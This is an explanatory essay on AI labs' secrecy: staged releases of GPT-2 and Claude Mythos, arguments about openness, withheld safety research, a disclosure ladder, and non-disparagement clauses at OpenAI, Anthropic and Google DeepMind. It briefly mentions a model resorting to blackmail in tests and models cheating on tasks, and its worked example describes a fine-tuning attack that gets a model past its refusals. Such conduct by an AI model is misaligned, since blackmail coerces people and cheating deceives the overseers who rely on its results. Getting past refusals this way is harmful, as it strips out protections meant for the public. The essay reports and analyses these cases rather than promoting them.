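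The partners produced useful evidence. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the next largest 6.72, and OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute got the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of texts. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

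Two master's students at Brown University published a replica of GPT-2 to show that withholding the original was futile, and by August OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that Connor Leahy, working independently, announced a replica and said he would release it in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI staff and others.

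The lack of misuse during those nine months proves little, because one would expect it whether the delay worked or the model was never very dangerous. The period after November is more informative, because anyone could then download the full model and the widespread abuse people had feared still did not happen.

Jack Clark, who worked on the release and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on it five years later in his newsletter *Import AI* (2024). He wrote that everything OpenAI had feared did happen, but mostly with far better models that came out much later, and with less severe effects than he had expected. The most disruptive use he saw was people filling the internet with low-grade text to earn money, which OpenAI hadn't listed. He suspected that fewer groups would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply released it, since some wanted to prove the company wrong. He also estimated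 that training such a model cost about $50,000 in 2019 and about $250 by 2024, which means secrecy could not have contained it for long. Models have improved a great deal since Clark wrote this in June 2024, so his judgement that the harms were mild may not hold for later ones.

When OpenAI held back GPT-2, EFF, an American digital rights group, warned that other large companies might come to see such secrecy as acceptable, which would turn AI research into an arms race between corporate giants. Companies did become more secretive, but mainly after ChatGPT showed how much money was at stake. In 2025, OpenAI described its caution over GPT-2 as out of proportion to what the model could do. Miles Brundage, its former policy lead, who had worked on the release, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

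Anthropic had much more evidence of danger when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the model wrote working attacks on known flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, where its predecessor had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. It also found a bug in the OpenBSD operating system that people had missed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other makers of critical software, so that they could repair their products first (Schneier on Security, *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and confirmed a jump in exploiting flaws, but found the practical gain in discovering them unclear.

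### The case for openness

Outsiders need a company's methods and data to check its claim that a model is safe. Developers may honestly believe a false claim about safety, because a dangerous flaw may not show for months, whereas poor mathematical ability is obvious to everyone. Outside critics should therefore catch more mistakes about safety than about ability.

Publication makes such checks possible but doesn't ensure that anyone carries them out. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on making AI behave as intended. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Still, the papers were public, and anybody could have tested them.

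Openness also spreads safety methods to labs that would never have developed them. If one company learns how to stop its models from cheating on tasks and keeps the method secret, its own customers are safer, but other companies' models go on cheating. AI systems can harm people who never chose to use them, so the public has an interest in the safety of every lab, including the most careless.

Another argument for openness is that it keeps power from becoming concentrated. Elon Musk said when he co-founded OpenAI in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. The restrictions on Mythos revived this argument. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, from the Stimson Center, a think tank, argues against ever-tighter limits on access. JPMorganChase, the only bank among the model's eleven launch partners, could search its systems for flaws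 with a tool that most of its competitors lacked. But publishing methods only partly spreads power, because if every lab knows the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power and data.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that last point in 2017, when the big labs still published most of their research. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he asked whether more openness would be good for the world and reached different answers for different periods and kinds of information.

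Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the short term, because more people could use existing techniques at almost no extra cost. Over a somewhat longer period, a lab that opens up voluntarily probably speeds progress, but a law or norm that forces every lab to do so might slow it, because companies that can't profit from their discoveries may spend less on research. He expected faster progress to be beneficial on balance in both periods.

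His long-term analysis concerns AI far more capable than people. Such AI raises the control problem of making it do what its designers intend, and the political problem of ensuring that whoever controls it uses it for the common good. He expected openness to make such AI arrive only slightly sooner. How much that matters depends on one's values. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so a person who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want the benefits soon. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care much more about avoiding a catastrophe than about getting the benefits a few years early.

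Bostrom gave more weight to the effect of openness on competition. Suppose a lab has finished a very powerful system but needs six more months to make it safe. If its rivals are a year behind, it can wait and still be ahead. If it has published everything and they are a month behind, waiting means a less careful lab takes the lead. The same applies if safety measures make the system slower, say by a factor of a hundred. The more labs there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

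Even with secrecy, real leads may be too short to allow a pause for safety work. DeepSeek, for example, matched OpenAI's o1 within about four months. A lead also helps safety only if the leading company uses it for safety work. A secretive company that uses its extra months to launch more products keeps the option of pausing, which Bostrom valued, but the public gains nothing from that option if the company never pauses.

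But he also saw benefits in involving outsiders, who may be less biased about a system's safety and care more about the public good. He doubted one popular argument for openness, that many AI systems would keep each other in check, because labs that share code may build systems with the same flaw. He thought openness would make it harder for a small group to seize the benefits of AI, but would also make worldwide coordination harder. He judged that its overall political effect would probably reduce humanity's chances of avoiding catastrophe.

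His conclusions differ by what a lab is open about:

| Subject of openness | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good while very advanced AI is far off; later it may tighten the race |
| Safety methods and risks | Good, as long as they don't reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: society can prepare better, but rivals may speed up |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good: rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to cut corners |

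A lab could therefore publish freely at first and become more secretive later. But Bostrom noted that a lab free to change its mind can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. OpenAI, for example, retreated from its 2015 promises of openness in its GPT-4 report. Bostrom's analysis gives companies some support for withholding training methods as AI becomes more powerful, but none for hiding a safety comparison because their own model did badly.

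### Attackers, defenders and software flaws

Bostrom was mostly concerned with races between labs. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) considered deliberate misuse and asked when a publication helps attackers more than defenders.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a finding but couldn't discover it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 groups want to misuse a method. Ten could work it out themselves and 60 couldn't follow a paper about it, so a paper helps the other 30. If the researchers also release working code, and only 20 groups couldn't run it, the release helps 70. Releasing trained weights helps groups that have the skill but can't pay for the training.

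Defenders gain from publication if they learn something new from it, if a good defence exists, and if they can get that defence to everyone who needs it. Software flaws largely meet all three conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also find many flaws without help, so keeping one secret protects less than it seems to. For these reasons, security researchers usually publish a flaw after giving the software's maker time to fix it.

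In other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only full remedy was to replace the whole lock system. In the 1960s, publishing how to enrich uranium would have helped countries build nuclear bombs without helping anyone defend against them.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI resemble the locks more than the software, because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Automatic detection may not solve the problem, because a phone company would have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a public detector to select the fakes that pass. Grover is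 a model that writes fake news, and its developers found that articles which had slipped past their detector were harder to catch afterwards.

Advocates of publication at the time relied heavily on lessons from computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, defended the immediate release of his team's language model, arguing that researchers need access to dangerous tools to guard against them. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that those guarding against misuse are often companies like Facebook, whose own researchers could have had the same insight without the paper. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

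They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing, since if every lab reasons that way, everything gets published. They want researchers to follow the rule they would like the whole field to follow. This is ethically attractive, but a lab that follows the rule alone may achieve very little, as OpenAI found with GPT-2.

The paper's conclusion covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out accidents, economic growth, scientific progress and public oversight of the labs, any of which could justify publishing a finding that slightly helps criminals. The paper's contrast between AI and software is also hard to apply to Mythos, an AI model that is dangerous because it can exploit software flaws, which people can patch. The paper's framework therefore supports Anthropic's decision to let defenders use Mythos first. The comparison with software fails where flaws don't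 get patched, as with old devices that nobody updates, or if a model finds flaws faster than volunteers can repair them.

### Safety research that stays inside companies

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that companies should share safety methods, yet some of that work remains unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay by a participant in the MATS training programme for safety researchers, collects staff accounts and possible reasons for this. Its author is confident that labs keep some safety research internal but calls the explanations partly speculative.

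Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished and that it should do more to publish it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that most of its research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) is published. Both may be right, because French-Owen was describing a large effort to address practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and abuse. Much of that work is engineering that would not normally be written up.

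Lack of time is the most innocent explanation for unpublished research and probably accounts for a lot of it. A senior Anthropic researcher said that people there are "generally very free to publish things" but weigh the usefulness of a paper against the work of writing it. In 2023, another described a policy of publishing safety research, though not all of it, even when publication hurt the company commercially.

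The evidence that companies fear bad publicity is stronger, because former employees describe it from experience. Steven Adler said he met resistance on several projects at OpenAI when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher there found it much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution, which matches the memo on economic research by OpenAI's strategy chief. Gao felt no such pressure but warned that he might be atypical. Companies have some reason for this fear. One commenter on the essay recalled that when Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, many articles attacked Claude, although few other companies were publishing such tests.

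A company might also hide a safety method because it is impractical to use. If the method makes a model twice as slow, publishing it invites people to ask why the company's own product doesn't use it. This is plausible, but the essay gives no example.

The best evidence on competitive advantage comes from another industry, self-driving cars. Sandhaus and colleagues' *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) asked people at self-driving car companies why they rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as a private advantage rather than a public good. The data are expensive to collect, and the way a company labels them can reveal how its system works. One interviewee called data "the new gold". Another complained that many companies' cars keep collecting the same data around San Francisco.

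The comparison suggests that AI companies would keep secret the safety methods whose benefits customers notice. A passenger cares whether the car they are in crashes, and a business cares whether its chatbot invents figures or deletes files. A customer gains almost nothing from choosing the vendor least likely to cause a global catastrophe, because everyone shares that risk whichever vendor they use. Companies should therefore have less commercial reason to hide research on catastrophic risks, unless the same method makes the product more reliable. No AI lab employee quoted in the essay says a company withheld a safety method to stay ahead.

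Some safety research is hazardous, most clearly instructions for getting past a released model's safeguards. Methods for supervising models smarter than their supervisors may also make models more capable. Training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly for safety, had this effect and made chatbots profitable. Another worry is that models trained on papers about misbehaving AI will learn to misbehave. Alex Turner, who named this effect "self-fulfilling misalignment", doesn't think pessimists should stop publishing, since developers can filter such papers out of the training data.

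### Whether safety is a cover for commercial secrecy

A company that publishes safety methods while withholding capability methods, as Anthropic says it does, may be sincere about withholding them for safety. But a purely commercial company could do the same, and might publish safety papers to improve its reputation. There is less reason to believe a company that withholds both.

A company's motives are easiest to judge when safety and profit conflict. A company gives up something valuable when it publishes a safety method that would improve rivals' products, as Anthropic did with Constitutional AI, a way of training a model to follow written principles. If a company withholds a result that would help neither attackers nor rivals' research, danger can't be the reason. The Gemini comparison that Google DeepMind reportedly blocked looks like such a case.

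The race argument is harder to test because it covers almost anything a competitor would like to know, including a model's size. But a company worried about a race can also show its concern by slowing its own launches and by giving the withheld details to people who aren't racing, such as regulators. If it cites the race while releasing models as fast as it can, its secrecy is protecting its lead, whatever the company believes. When OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief scientist said openly that competition was a bigger reason than safety for withholding details.

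OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model in February 2019 fits the safety explanation better. The company had no product to protect at the time, and it published the full model nine months later. The decision also annoyed the research community, where free sharing of software is routine, as Shevlane notes in *Artefacts of Intelligence*. But OpenAI also benefited, because the decision brought it a lot of attention.

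The Mythos case is more ambiguous. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model and committed up to $100 million in free usage to its partners. But Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, points out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the announcement, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and sold the supposedly dangerous model to anyone who could pay. The release alone doesn't prove bad faith, because Anthropic had said in April that it would sell such models once it had suitable safeguards. The general version, Claude Fable 5, passes some requests to a weaker model. The delay served its stated purpose if those safeguards stop most attacks, but Marcus's suspicion is much more plausible if attackers can easily get round them.

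### Between full publication and secrecy

Delay is the simplest compromise. GPT-2's stages gave outsiders a sequence to follow, while an embargo with no stated condition can simply continue.

Labs can also share hazardous findings with each other. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The published description doesn't mention sharing remedies, and because the full text is not public, outsiders can't tell how binding it is. Academics and labs outside the group don't benefit from this sharing.

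Giving vetted researchers access lets outsiders check a claim without releasing the material to everyone. But the company usually chooses the researchers, who may fear losing access if they report something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access.

Navaie combines these options in a disclosure ladder published in July 2026. Its four levels run from full publication to delayed release. A committee decides on each restriction. Its members include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert, and they sign their names. They must state who could misuse the material and in what way, how likely and how severe the harm would be, whether redaction or limited access would reduce it, which level they chose, and when they will reconsider. They should not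 approve the restriction if any of these is missing. A public log records that something is being withheld, and anyone can appeal to a new committee. At least half of the new committee's members must have had no part in the first decision.

In a hypothetical case, researchers at a company discover that fine-tuning a model on 200 harmless-looking examples makes it answer dangerous questions it would normally refuse. The attack works on the company's own model, which customers can fine-tune on its servers, and on a rival's open-weight model. The researchers have also written a filter that recognises such examples.

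| Level | What the ladder allows | The invented finding |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data, tests and overall results | The fact that the attack works, how often, and on which models, once the company has protected its own service |
| L1: public with redactions | The same without dangerous details | A paper that omits the 200 examples and how the team chose them |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material for vetted outsiders | The examples and attack code, for a government testing institute and the rival |
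| L3: delayed release | The existence and reason now, the material later | The filter's code, after other companies that offer fine-tuning have had six months to install it |

The filter is a defence, but the team delays releasing it because attackers could use it to find examples that pass. The open-weight model is harder to deal with because the rival can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so the committee could wait forever for a fix. It might instead agree to reconsider after a year, or as soon as somebody else publishes the attack, since secrecy would then protect very little. The company also wants to claim that its filter reduces a catastrophic risk. Navaie requires such a claim to be supported by an independent replication or a hostile test by outsiders, as well as a report on attempts to break the filter.

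Suppose the company's communications staff notice that its own model broke after 200 examples and the rival's only after 400, and they ask the team to delete the comparison. The committee would have to say who could misuse it. An attacker might learn which model is easier to break, but the company has already protected its service, so this is a weak reason to delete the comparison, and it should stay in.

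A company can avoid the committee's scrutiny by claiming that the comparison is a business secret. Navaie intends the ladder to protect commercial confidentiality as well as safety, but the committee's questions are all about harm, so they don't test that claim. A company may also use its own safety team instead of the outside expert where the knowledge is proprietary, although claims as serious as this one still need a named external reviewer. Navaie tested whether coders could score eight published papers consistently against the wider code of practice, which gives little evidence of how a committee would behave when an employer wants a particular answer.

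Even an honest log of withheld material gives away information. Clark observed of VALL-E 2 that showing a technology is possible may do more to spread it than releasing the research. Outsiders who read the entry "fine-tuning attack, examples withheld" would learn that the company has a secret worth asking about, and attackers would learn where to start looking.

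## Contracts that forbid criticism

The safety and commercial arguments for secrecy apply to information that an attacker or a rival could use. A non-disparagement clause also covers criticism that contains no such information. Someone bound by one may be allowed to use published documents to explain how a company tested its model, but not to say that the tests were rushed.

### How the clause works

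A company can ask for a promise not to criticise it when it hires someone, when they leave, or in exchange for severance pay, and the timing determines what they lose by refusing. A recruit who refuses may lose the job, though few recruits expect to criticise a company they are about to join. Someone who turns down severance usually loses a few weeks' or months' salary beyond what they have earned. OpenAI asked people as they left and threatened to take away pay they had already earned, which put them under much more pressure.

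*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written after OpenAI's exit agreement became public, reproduces the agreement's main terms. The agreement banned "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Defamation law already lets companies sue over false statements. But a true statement can also be disparaging, so an accurate account of a botched safety test could break the contract.

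Bans on criticism can last much longer than other limits on former staff. According to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025), Google DeepMind has kept some people from joining rivals for up to a year. Its ban on criticism had no end date. This may be partly because DeepMind pays senior researchers while they wait to join a rival, so a longer wait costs it more in salaries, while extending a ban on criticism costs it nothing extra.

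A company can sue someone who breaks a promise not to criticize it. OpenAI's agreement made signers liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. A company that controls its former employees' shares can enforce the promise more easily by canceling the shares or blocking their sale, and the former employees then have to go to court to get the money.

OpenAI's agreement also required signers to keep its terms secret permanently. Outsiders therefore couldn't distinguish a former employee who had no complaints from one who had promised not to voice any. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed that everyone who was free to speak should say so publicly, which would make the others' silence more noticeable. It estimated that more than 500 people may have signed. At first, only five had publicly reported being released from non-disparagement.

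Some former OpenAI staff had joined organisations that test AI models or advise governments on them. One commenter on the post thought the clause would rarely affect that work, since people in such roles avoid attacking particular companies anyway. Another replied that a hidden personal reason to stay silent becomes a serious problem when an official does need to criticise a company. The reply is convincing, because colleagues can't allow for a conflict of interest they don't know about.

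### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kelsey Piper exposed the agreements in two reports for Vox in May 2024. In the first, she wrote that people who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity. For many, that equity was probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI's staff often expected to earn more from equity than from salary, and investors then valued the company at about $80 billion.

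OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign such agreements since at least 2017, when it was a non-profit and had no equity to take away. The threat to equity dated from 2019 and depended on two documents. The rules of the holding company that managed the equity said that departing employees would lose what they had earned unless they signed a general release within 60 days. Many employers ask for a general release, which is normally a promise not to sue over past events, but OpenAI's version also contained the lifelong ban on criticism.

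The holding company's rules also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero. OpenAI could decide who took part in tender offers, which are organised sales in which staff of a private company may sell their shares. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so an employee excluded from these sales might hold equity worth a lot on paper and be unable to turn it into cash.

In two cases that Piper examined, the exit papers expired after seven days. One person asked for another week, and a representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and learned that not signing "could impact your equity". A week is little time to find a lawyer and get advice on a contract that may affect millions of dollars.

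Most people signed. One former employee refused the first version and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity, but warned in new papers that he would not be eligible for future tender offers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, also refused to sign and believed he was giving up millions of dollars, according to TIME.

### OpenAI's retreat

On 18 May 2024, the day after Piper's first report, Sam Altman apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known its exit papers threatened to do so. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that his team had noticed the provision about a month earlier.

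Piper's second report undermined both accounts. Kwon had signed a letter that told departing staff about the 60-day rule, and Altman had signed the holding company's documents in April 2023. Executives sign many long documents, so the signatures don't prove that either man knew what he was signing. But the rule affected most of what OpenAI paid its staff, so it would be surprising if nobody had explained it to the chief executive.

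Altman's statement about never taking back equity could also be true without being very reassuring. If OpenAI barred a former employee from every tender offer, he would keep his equity but get nothing for it.

OpenAI then said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. In a memo of 23 May, reported by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees, so some remained bound.

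The release emails varied. Some said that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. One person who had worked there in 2017 was released only from the bans on criticism and on poaching staff or clients, so this person still had to keep the agreement secret and wasn't sure whether announcing the release would break that secrecy. OpenAI gave permission when asked, but others may have stayed silent because they didn't think to ask. Another signer pointed out that the agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both parties, so the legal force of an email from OpenAI was unclear.

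OpenAI was also vague about tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. But it didn't promise this, and it kept its power to exclude people from the offers. The company didn't say who had approved the threat made to the man who refused to sign.

Former staff still dispute how much Altman knew. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, stated in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the agreements and his part in them (Fortune, 2025). The declaration accompanied a brief by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The judge declined to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions she had to decide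 at that stage, so she made no finding on whether Markov was right.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement clauses, though with less money at stake. In July 2024, after an outsider made the practice public, one of its co-founders wrote that the company had routinely put such clauses in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June, and now thought their routine use conflicted with its mission.

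The co-founder said that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention them. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it. The company then said it was not claiming that it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, indirectly admitting that it had. It released at least one former employee from the whole clause, but its public promise covered only safety, so someone who wanted to criticise its business deals had less protection.

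People who refused Anthropic's terms gave up severance pay, which companies usually offer only to staff they dismiss or lay off. A start-up founder in the discussion said that the severance templates he had received from a leading investor and a leading law firm each banned criticism and required the agreement to be kept secret. Anthropic may therefore have copied standard wording without much thought. But the secrecy misled the public just as OpenAI's had, and Anthropic announced the change to its contracts only after somebody else raised the matter.

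### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban

Google DeepMind put its clause against criticism in documents that staff signed when they joined or while they worked there. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many staff in London had accepted it as a condition of employment. Refusing to sign anything when they leave, as Kokotajlo did at OpenAI, would not free them from it.

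Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, says he objected to the clause in September 2026 through a formal protected disclosure, a report that employers cannot legally punish someone for making. He says nothing changed. He resigned in October over Google's military work. Google had agreed earlier that year to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings for "any lawful government purpose", though with restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

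On 21 October the BBC published its interview with Sofia Liguori, the London research engineer who had also resigned over military work. She spoke despite the clause and said that colleagues feared for their careers. "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak," she said, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google replied that it had dedicated channels for staff to raise concerns safely and strict policies against retaliation, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Those channels may help someone who wants managers to investigate a problem, but they don't help someone who has already failed to persuade them and wants to tell the public why they are leaving.

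Kirsch posted the wording of his clause the same day. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and had no exception for protected disclosures. Liguori's interview prompted other British staff to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. IBTimes UK, citing the Washington Post, reported that dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel.

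On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A spokesperson said on 3 November that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires, so that the ban on disparaging the company would apply only while they worked there. The change did not affect existing contracts. Current staff asked Google to delete the clause from their contracts, according to NDTV. Google did not say whether it would, and it had announced no such change by early December.

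### British law

The law would stop Google from enforcing part of the clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term in a worker's agreement with an employer to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. This exception applies even though Kirsch's contract did not include it. Section 43J does not affect the rest of the clause, however, and most criticism of a company is not a protected disclosure.

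For a disclosure to qualify, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to somebody's health or safety, or another failure on the Act's list. The failure can occur in any country, so disclosures about military systems used abroad can qualify.

The Act protects workers most readily when they report a problem to their employer. Those who go to the press must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. Unless the failure is exceptionally serious, they must also meet one of three conditions: they have already reported the problem to the employer or the proper regulator, they have good reason to fear punishment if they do, or no regulator covers the matter and they reasonably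 fear that the employer would destroy the evidence.

The following examples are invented. They concern an engineer who has left a British AI lab and whose contract forbids all criticism.

| What she does | Probable result under section 43J |
|---|---|
| Tells a newspaper that the lab's models are worse than its rivals' | No protection, since poor quality is not a listed failure |
| Tells a newspaper that AI companies should not work for armies | No protection, since this is an opinion about lawful business |
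| Shows the lab test results suggesting that its model could help someone spread a disease | Protected, if she reasonably believes they show a danger to health and that reporting them is in the public interest |
| Gives a newspaper the same results after the lab ignores them | Protected, if she believes they are true, isn't doing it for gain, and going to the press is reasonable |
| Gives a newspaper details of a classified weapons system | No protection if revealing them is itself a crime |

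In the first two cases she reveals no secret and puts nobody in danger, yet the clause still applies. Liguori's statement that Google's military work made her ashamed would probably get no protection either. To win large damages, Google would still have to prove that the criticism had cost it money, which would be difficult for a company of its size. It could also ask a court to forbid further criticism, but that would draw far more attention to the criticism.

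According to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*, from September 2027 a newer British law will bar employers from using contracts to stop workers from speaking out about harassment or discrimination. It makes an exception for special agreements, for which the government has proposed requiring independent advice and a 14-day cooling-off period. Thompsons' *Non-Disclosure Agreements* notes that the law also covers non-disparagement clauses. But it won't apply to contracts already signed, and it doesn't protect criticism of how a company tests or sells AI.

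### American law

In the United States, whether such a clause binds someone depends on their job, what they say and whom they tell. In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which protects employees who act together over their pay and conditions, ruled against McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital that had offered severance agreements with broad confidentiality duties and bans on criticism. The board held that merely offering such terms was illegal, because accepting them meant giving up the right to discuss working conditions.

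The ruling has limited value for AI researchers. The law behind it doesn't cover supervisors and managers, who often know most about a company's decisions. A complaint about exhausting hours before a launch clearly concerns working conditions, but a complaint that the finished model might help criminals may not. The board also tends to reverse its positions when a new president appoints new members. In February 2025 its acting general counsel withdrew guidance that had interpreted the ruling broadly.

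Securities law gives stronger protection to a narrower kind of speech, the reporting of possible securities violations. A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, bars anyone from impeding such reports to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, because its separation agreements made departing staff give up any reward for reporting violations.

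One or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC in 2024 that OpenAI had broken this rule. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from their law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, alleges that OpenAI's bans on criticism made no exception for reports to the SEC. It also alleges that the company required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, to keep quiet about agreements that themselves broke securities law, and to give up the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers.

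The complaint asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's contracts with non-disclosure terms, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell past and current employees about their rights. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. The four points are allegations by one side's lawyers, not findings by the SEC.

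Senator Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had long campaigned for whistleblowers, followed up with a letter to Altman (Grassley, 2024). He asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. A low number would have been hard to interpret, because many employees would probably never ask for permission if doing so warned their employer and identified them.

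Even if the SEC upheld every allegation, the rule would protect only people who report to the SEC, not a former researcher who tells a journalist that a company rushed its safety tests. OpenAI might have had more trouble with ordinary contract law, under which each side normally has to give something in return for the other's promise. OpenAI offered employees nothing for the ban on criticism except equity they had already earned. The company could have replied that employees had accepted the equity on condition that they sign a release when they left. One signer later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

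### Why people obey a doubtful clause

Few people want to spend years in court to find out whether a contract binds them. Suppose a former employee has $2 million in unsold equity and thinks there is only a 5% chance that the company would, or could, take it away if she published a critical article. By her estimate, the article would still cost her $100,000 on average, and she gains no money by writing it. The company pays nothing to keep the clause in the contract. It never has to sue anyone, and if it did, it might lose, which would free everyone else who had signed.

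William Saunders, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, spoke to TIME after the company told him it did not intend to enforce his agreement. He said that speaking might still make him lose access to equity worth millions of dollars. An employee at Google DeepMind doubted that the company's clause was enforceable but thought this made its purpose worse: "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people." The clause could also have been an old template that nobody had reconsidered. But if Kirsch complained about it in September, Google had at least three weeks to reconsider it before the BBC interview.

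Another OpenAI signer, who later worked at METR, gives a less dramatic account in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. They had sold all their equity the year before and could not remember ever worrying about a financial penalty. They thought signing had probably had some effect on them, mainly because they wanted AI companies to see them as someone who keeps agreements, but they had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. They thought confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power over researchers and the wish to appear neutral did more to discourage criticism.

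These accounts suggest that the clause most affects people who still hold equity or who feel bound by their word regardless of how a court might rule. Liguori and Kirsch defied theirs, so it doesn't silence everyone. But the public hears mostly from people who spoke despite the clause, and has no way to count those who stayed silent because of it.

### Promises not to enforce

Google's assurance of 30 October helps its former employees less than deleting the clause would. An executive gave it inside the company, and new managers could reverse it. English courts sometimes hold a company to such a promise if somebody has relied on it, but the company can often withdraw it for the future by giving reasonable notice. Ten years later, a former employee might have trouble proving what the executive said. If both sides signed an amendment removing the clause, Google could no longer enforce it.

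Deleting the clause also matters to people like the METR signer, who want to be known for keeping agreements. Deletion would free them from the obligation, whereas a promise not to enforce the clause would only let them break their word without punishment. If Google never intends to use the clause, it would lose almost nothing by sending everyone who signed it a short signed waiver.

### The case for confidentiality

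Employers have good reasons to demand confidentiality. Staff may know very expensive training methods, unrepaired security flaws, or private facts about colleagues and customers. The UK government's factsheet on the new rules, *Non-Disclosure Agreements*, accepts such agreements as a legitimate way to protect commercially sensitive information.

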